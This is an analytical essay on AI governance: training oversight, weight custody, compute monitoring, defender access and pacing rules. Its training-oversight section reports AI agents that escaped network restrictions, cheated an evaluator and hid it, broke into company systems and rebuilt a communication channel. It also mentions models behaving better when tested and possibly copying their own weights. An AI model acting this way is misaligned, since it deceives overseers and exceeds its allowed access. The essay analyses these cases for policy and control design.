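A governance function is specific to AI if general schemes of regulation have no category for it, or if doing it depends on a property that no earlier regulated product had. Writing standards, testing, auditing, licensing and withdrawing products meet neither condition, because regulators have done them for decades. Five other functions are more plausibly specific to AI: overseeing training and internal use, guarding model weights, monitoring computing power, choosing which defenders get a capable model first, and setting how fast capabilities grow.

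The lack of an existing category for a function is, on its own, weak evidence that the function is specific to AI. The three components of control that Hood and colleagues describe are so broad that almost any work on a risk fits one of them, and work that doesn't fit may still be old. For example, governments rationed petrol and penicillin during the Second World War, long before anyone classified risk regulation. The condition about properties matters more, but every new product has some property that older ones lacked, so a new property should count only if it changes how the regulator has to work.

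### The sceptical case

A sceptic would say that all five functions are ordinary regulation under new names. On this view, overseeing training is a kind of factory safety regulation, and guarding weights is keeping secrets. Monitoring computing power is tracking a dangerous ingredient, choosing the first users is rationing, and setting the pace is what central banks do when they manage the growth of credit.

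The sceptic's view has some historical support. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different species, some of which they had voluntarily suspended. Although the science was new, the rules that followed relied on familiar measures, namely laboratories with graded levels of containment and committees that reviewed experiments.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a longer list, with fifty older mechanisms of control. It includes the poll before a rocket launch, in which any station can hold the launch, and the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the factory. They define control as an accountable person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and they say the institutional conditions for this are "not peculiar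 to AI". Almost every mechanism on their list began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

A sceptic can add that claims of novelty are convenient, because legislators can cite novelty as a reason to wait for more research, and developers can cite it to argue for special rules in place of the liability and consumer laws that already bind them.

But with fifty examples and a loose enough comparison, almost anything new will resemble something old. A football referee and an AI evaluator both judge other people's conduct, yet experience in one job would be little help in the other. A precedent is good evidence that a function is not new only if regulators could use its methods without redesigning them around the property that is supposed to be new.

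### Oversight of training and internal use

Developers do most of this work themselves. A few laws call for private reports on internal use, but American and European developers do not need an authority's permission to start a training run.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the UN scientific panel's account of what happened. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

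After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Outside scrutiny of the OpenAI incident came late, and OpenAI largely set its terms. The company reviewed the incident with external advisers, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026). It also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events but began well after the first unauthorised traffic.

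The law did not clearly require more. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that the Act places some duties during development on developers of models with systemic risk, but that tools a company builds purely for itself remain largely outside any formal regime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies to its released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

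OpenAI stopped work several times. In July it suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Right after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before restarting it. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI made the announcement.

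OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a considerable burden when competitors may not be doing the same.

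In September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star".

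卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train a model argues in writing that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team replies.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
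4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI also required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

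Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. OpenAI has used its power, and most companies can't show that they have done the same. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can drop its internal rules.

The nearest precedent is the regulation of hazardous installations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation, which they may not operate until the regulator accepts the case. OpenAI's procedure is similar but doesn't require a regulator's acceptance.

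The sceptic is therefore right about much of this function. Other industries can also cause harm before a product goes on sale, as when an oil platform explodes or a laboratory leaks. A government could require safety cases, incident reports and inspections for training runs using existing kinds of legal instrument.

The methods are harder to transfer, because a model can look for ways around the precautions. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. Some models also apparently behave better when they recognise a test, unlike a pressure valve on an oil platform, which works the same way during an inspection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as specific to "a given context". For a model in training, that context includes the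 model's growing ability to defeat its containment, so a safety case that was sound in the first week may not be in the sixth.

OpenAI's precautions already reflect this difference. Under them, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning may teach the model to disguise what it is doing. The company also stores records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can edit, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments.

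Oversight of training is partly specific to AI. The legal instruments are old, but inspectors would need new methods for a product that can plan around them. Regulators have long dealt with clever people who hide things, such as bank traders who conceal their losses. But a bank can dismiss a dishonest trader, and a court can imprison one, so most traders have a reason to behave even when nobody is watching. Nobody knows how to give a model a comparable reason, so its overseers depend heavily on containment and monitoring.

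### Custody of model weights

Custody means keeping model weights from anyone who shouldn't have them. Developers do this work too. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard for that protection. Better protection can delay development. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better.

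A developer can store a model's weights in few places, require two people to approve access, and limit how fast data can leave the building. The speed limit is effective because the files are so large. If the weights fill one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits), a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, the theft takes more than nine days, and security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

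Dangerous pathogens are a closer precedent for protecting model weights than nuclear material is. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, and copying a file leaves nothing missing. A thief needs only a tiny sample of a pathogen and can grow the rest. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory sent the letters containing it that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Laboratories can't detect that kind of theft by measuring what is in the freezer, so biosecurity rules rely on vetting people and restricting access, which are also the main defences for model weights.

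Secret software is an even closer comparison. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool apparently from the NSA. The next month, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Like a model's weights, the tool could be copied without loss and worked for anyone who had it, and nobody could recall it.

Unlike an intelligence agency, which can lock a hacking tool away until it is needed, a developer has to run its weights on thousands of chips to serve customers. Banks have a similar problem, because they keep the keys to payment systems secret while using them constantly. A more unusual danger is that a model might copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. This is another case of a product working around its containment, so it belongs with the oversight of training and internal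 use.

Custody is not specific to AI. Governments already require defence contractors to vet their staff, separate their networks and accept inspections before holding classified information, and they could require the same of frontier developers.

### Monitoring computing power

Records of chips and cloud services can show that someone is training a very large model, though nobody can see a dangerous ability forming inside the data centre. No government appears to have complete information. The US Commerce Department learns about some chips through export licences, and the European Commission relies mainly on developers' own estimates of training compute.

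A cloud company could identify a training run of the size that California regulates, 10^26 operations, from its bills alone. Chips like those in the European Commission's example each perform about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run would need around 2.3 million chip-days, or 26,000 chips for 90 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $112 million.

A customer that wanted to avoid notice could divide the work among five cloud companies, each of which would see about 5,200 chips. Splitting a single training run across distant data centres is awkward, but developers are getting better at it. To detect such a run, an authority would have to combine the companies' records and find out who controlled each account. Even then, like an inspector outside a data centre, it might not be able to tell training from ordinary use.

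Banking law deals with nearly the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Criminals respond by making many smaller deposits, so the law also forbids splitting deposits to avoid a report. Drug control is another precedent. A 1988 UN convention has governments monitor trade in the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. In both cases, officials monitor something visible because the activity they care about is hidden.

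Checking who rents computing power from another continent is not a function specific to AI, even though computing power leaves no residue. Money also crosses borders electronically, and banks have to identify their foreign customers. Remote rental worries Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to block remote access from China to data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

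Compute monitoring is therefore ordinary regulation. Drafters could copy much of a law on cloud customers from the rules against money laundering, including the ban on splitting transactions to avoid reporting. They would have to revise the reporting threshold more often as algorithms improve.

### Choosing which defenders come first

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. If defenders get it first, they can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI credits its president, Greg Brockman, with the term "defenders window" for this period.

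Anthropic used the idea in April 2026 for Project Glasswing. It gave its Mythos model to organisations it had chosen itself, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. The partners could look for flaws in their own programs and in others that many people depend on. By June the US government was also involved in deciding who could use some new models.

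The choice is difficult because each additional partner repairs more software but also gives intruders another possible point of access. Suppose each partner has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such failure in three months is then about 3 per cent with 10 partners and about 14 per cent with 50. Fifty might still be the better choice if the additional 40 run hospitals and power stations that would otherwise stay unprotected.

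Security researchers have made similar choices for decades. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the flaw. Since 2008, Microsoft has also given selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protection for customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from this program for breaching its confidentiality agreement after attack code had leaked. Sharing with Glasswing partners carries much the same risk.

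The precedent doesn't settle who should get early access to a model like Mythos. A researcher who finds a single flaw knows to tell the maker first, because only the maker can repair it. But Mythos can find flaws in almost any software, so nearly every organisation has some claim to early access. Rationing offers a precedent for choosing among them. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, most governments published an order of priority that put health workers and the people at greatest risk near the front. A similar list for AI might begin with the makers of widely used software and the operators of hospitals, power grids and banks.

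Choosing a model's first users is not a function specific to AI. Rationing is one of the oldest jobs of government, and no property of the model requires a new method of doing it. The function does pass the test on a literal reading, because Hood and colleagues have no obvious category for deciding who receives a scarce benefit, but the missing category shows only that their scheme is about controlling risks.

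Unlike the older schemes, Glasswing had no public rule. A hospital that was low on a vaccine list could read why and complain to an elected official. A foreign hospital that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to, and the same would be true if American officials had made the choice.

### Proposals to set the pace

The most ambitious proposals would limit how fast frontier capabilities grow across the whole industry. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow down, and he committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but details remained to be worked out. Employees of AI companies also wrote their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

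Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. He proposed five principles for legislation. Three are familiar: risk assessments that also cover internal use, independent tests and audits that can lead to a model being blocked, and evaluators inside the companies. The other two concern pace. A developer could not train or deploy more capable models unless its safeguards had improved to match, and it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

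Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and keeps the chain reaction from running away. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next.

An invented example shows how the control rod would work. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model cuts the time needed to build the next by 30 per cent. The table gives the day each generation is finished with no wait, with the 14-day wait Anthropic plans to try voluntarily, and with a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range.

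| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| 2 | Day 306 | Day 320 | Day 381 |
| 3 | Day 394 | Day 422 | Day 544 |
| 4 | Day 456 | Day 498 | Day 681 |
| 5 | Day 499 | Day 555 | Day 799 |

Without a wait, the intervals keep shrinking and, in theory, every later generation arrives before day 600 (180 ÷ 0.3). In practice, projects would reach other limits first, such as training time. With a 75-day wait, a developer can complete at most about five generations a year, however good its models become. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so it would hardly restrain a developer until progress had become extremely fast.

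The wait would not limit how much each generation improves on the last. A developer could also keep working with its previous model during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than in the table. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, because developers save many intermediate versions during training and could claim that the one they are using is old.

Altman and Brockman published a different proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

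OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the most important recent improvements.

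### Objections to pacing

Competition is the most common objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so one that pauses alone may lose its position without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, and a company with such commitments needs to keep selling better models.

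Countries face the same problem. President Trump has cited the danger that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei proposes tightening export controls so that American companies have a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. This could work for a time, but it depends on controls that China is trying to get around, and Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

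Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he thinks safe development is possible. If safe development is not possible, a slower pace only postpones the disaster.

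A leading developer could also gain from rules that hold back its challengers, so its motives for supporting them are open to question. The blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) welcomes a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint body for safety standards. But in most industries, competition authorities suspect a cartel when competitors agree to slow down together. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Anthropic's delay of its own next model by at least six weeks is some evidence that it is sincere, though a short delay hurts a leader less than it would hurt a company that was behind.

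### Central banks as a precedent

Central banks and bank regulators already try to control how fast a whole industry grows. Since the 2008 financial crisis, one of their tools has been the counter-cyclical buffer. When lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy, regulators can make banks fund more of it with shareholders' money. This makes lending more expensive and lets banks absorb larger losses. When lending slows, regulators relax the requirement.

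*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar system for models that developers use internally. "Macro-prudential" means concerned with the safety of a whole sector rather than one company. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator could then notice, for instance, that the same jailbreak worked on models at two laboratories. If capabilities across the sector started growing faster, it could require more testing, stricter isolation and slower deployment.

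The requirements for each model would depend partly on an estimate of how much damage it could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", is the product of effective training compute (C), the model's autonomy (A) and its reach (R), meaning how many users and systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the sector. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 8 × 10^25. A completely isolated model would score zero because its reach is 0. That is too optimistic after the Hugging Face incident, so the proposal sets a minimum reach for very capable models.

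Two other measures adjust the requirements. The first is the number of hours of expert testing, which count for more when testers are independent or have deeper access. On its illustrative scale, an hour of testing with access to the model's full weights counts five times as much as an hour through an ordinary API. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure.

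Developers would have a strong incentive to manipulate these numbers. In the example, persuading the coordinator that autonomy is 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the score. Banks have manipulated their own estimates of risk, and international regulators responded by setting a floor. Once the latest rules are fully in force, a bank's own calculation cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. The AI proposal would similarly have developers publish both their own figure and a standard one.

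The proposal acknowledges where its comparison with banking fails. AI capability has no equivalent of the balance sheet that accountants can check at a bank, and nobody constantly reassesses a laboratory's risk as markets do a bank's. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while credit cycles last years, so officials have less time to think. Nobody has a remedy for a dangerous model that has already spread comparable to a central bank's emergency loan to a failing bank. These differences make the scheme's numbers much less reliable than a bank's capital ratio, and its precise formulas could give officials false confidence.

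Controlling the general pace of development is not a function specific to AI. Governments have slowed other industries through fishing quotas, limits on credit and pauses in research. A cap on AI capability, or a rule that safeguards must keep up with capability, is a demanding version of the same function.

The waiting period is more plausibly specific to AI, because the case for it depends on a product that helps design its own successor. Machine tools also make machine tools, and engineers use computers to design faster computers, but human engineers still set the pace, and no regulator has needed to limit how soon a factory may use a new machine tool. If models come to do most of the research, human engineers would no longer limit the pace, and a regulator would have to control a feedback loop inside a single company. Nuclear reactors also contain a feedback loop, but physicists can calculate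 how fast it runs, and reactors do not design their successors.

A waiting period is specific to AI only to the extent that models take over the research. While people still direct the work, it is close to an ordinary cooling-off rule. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Enforcement would depend on the oversight of internal use, because a developer that broke the rule would do so on its own computers, with a model that nobody outside had seen. A legislature that passed a waiting period without giving inspectors access to those computers would have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it had complied.
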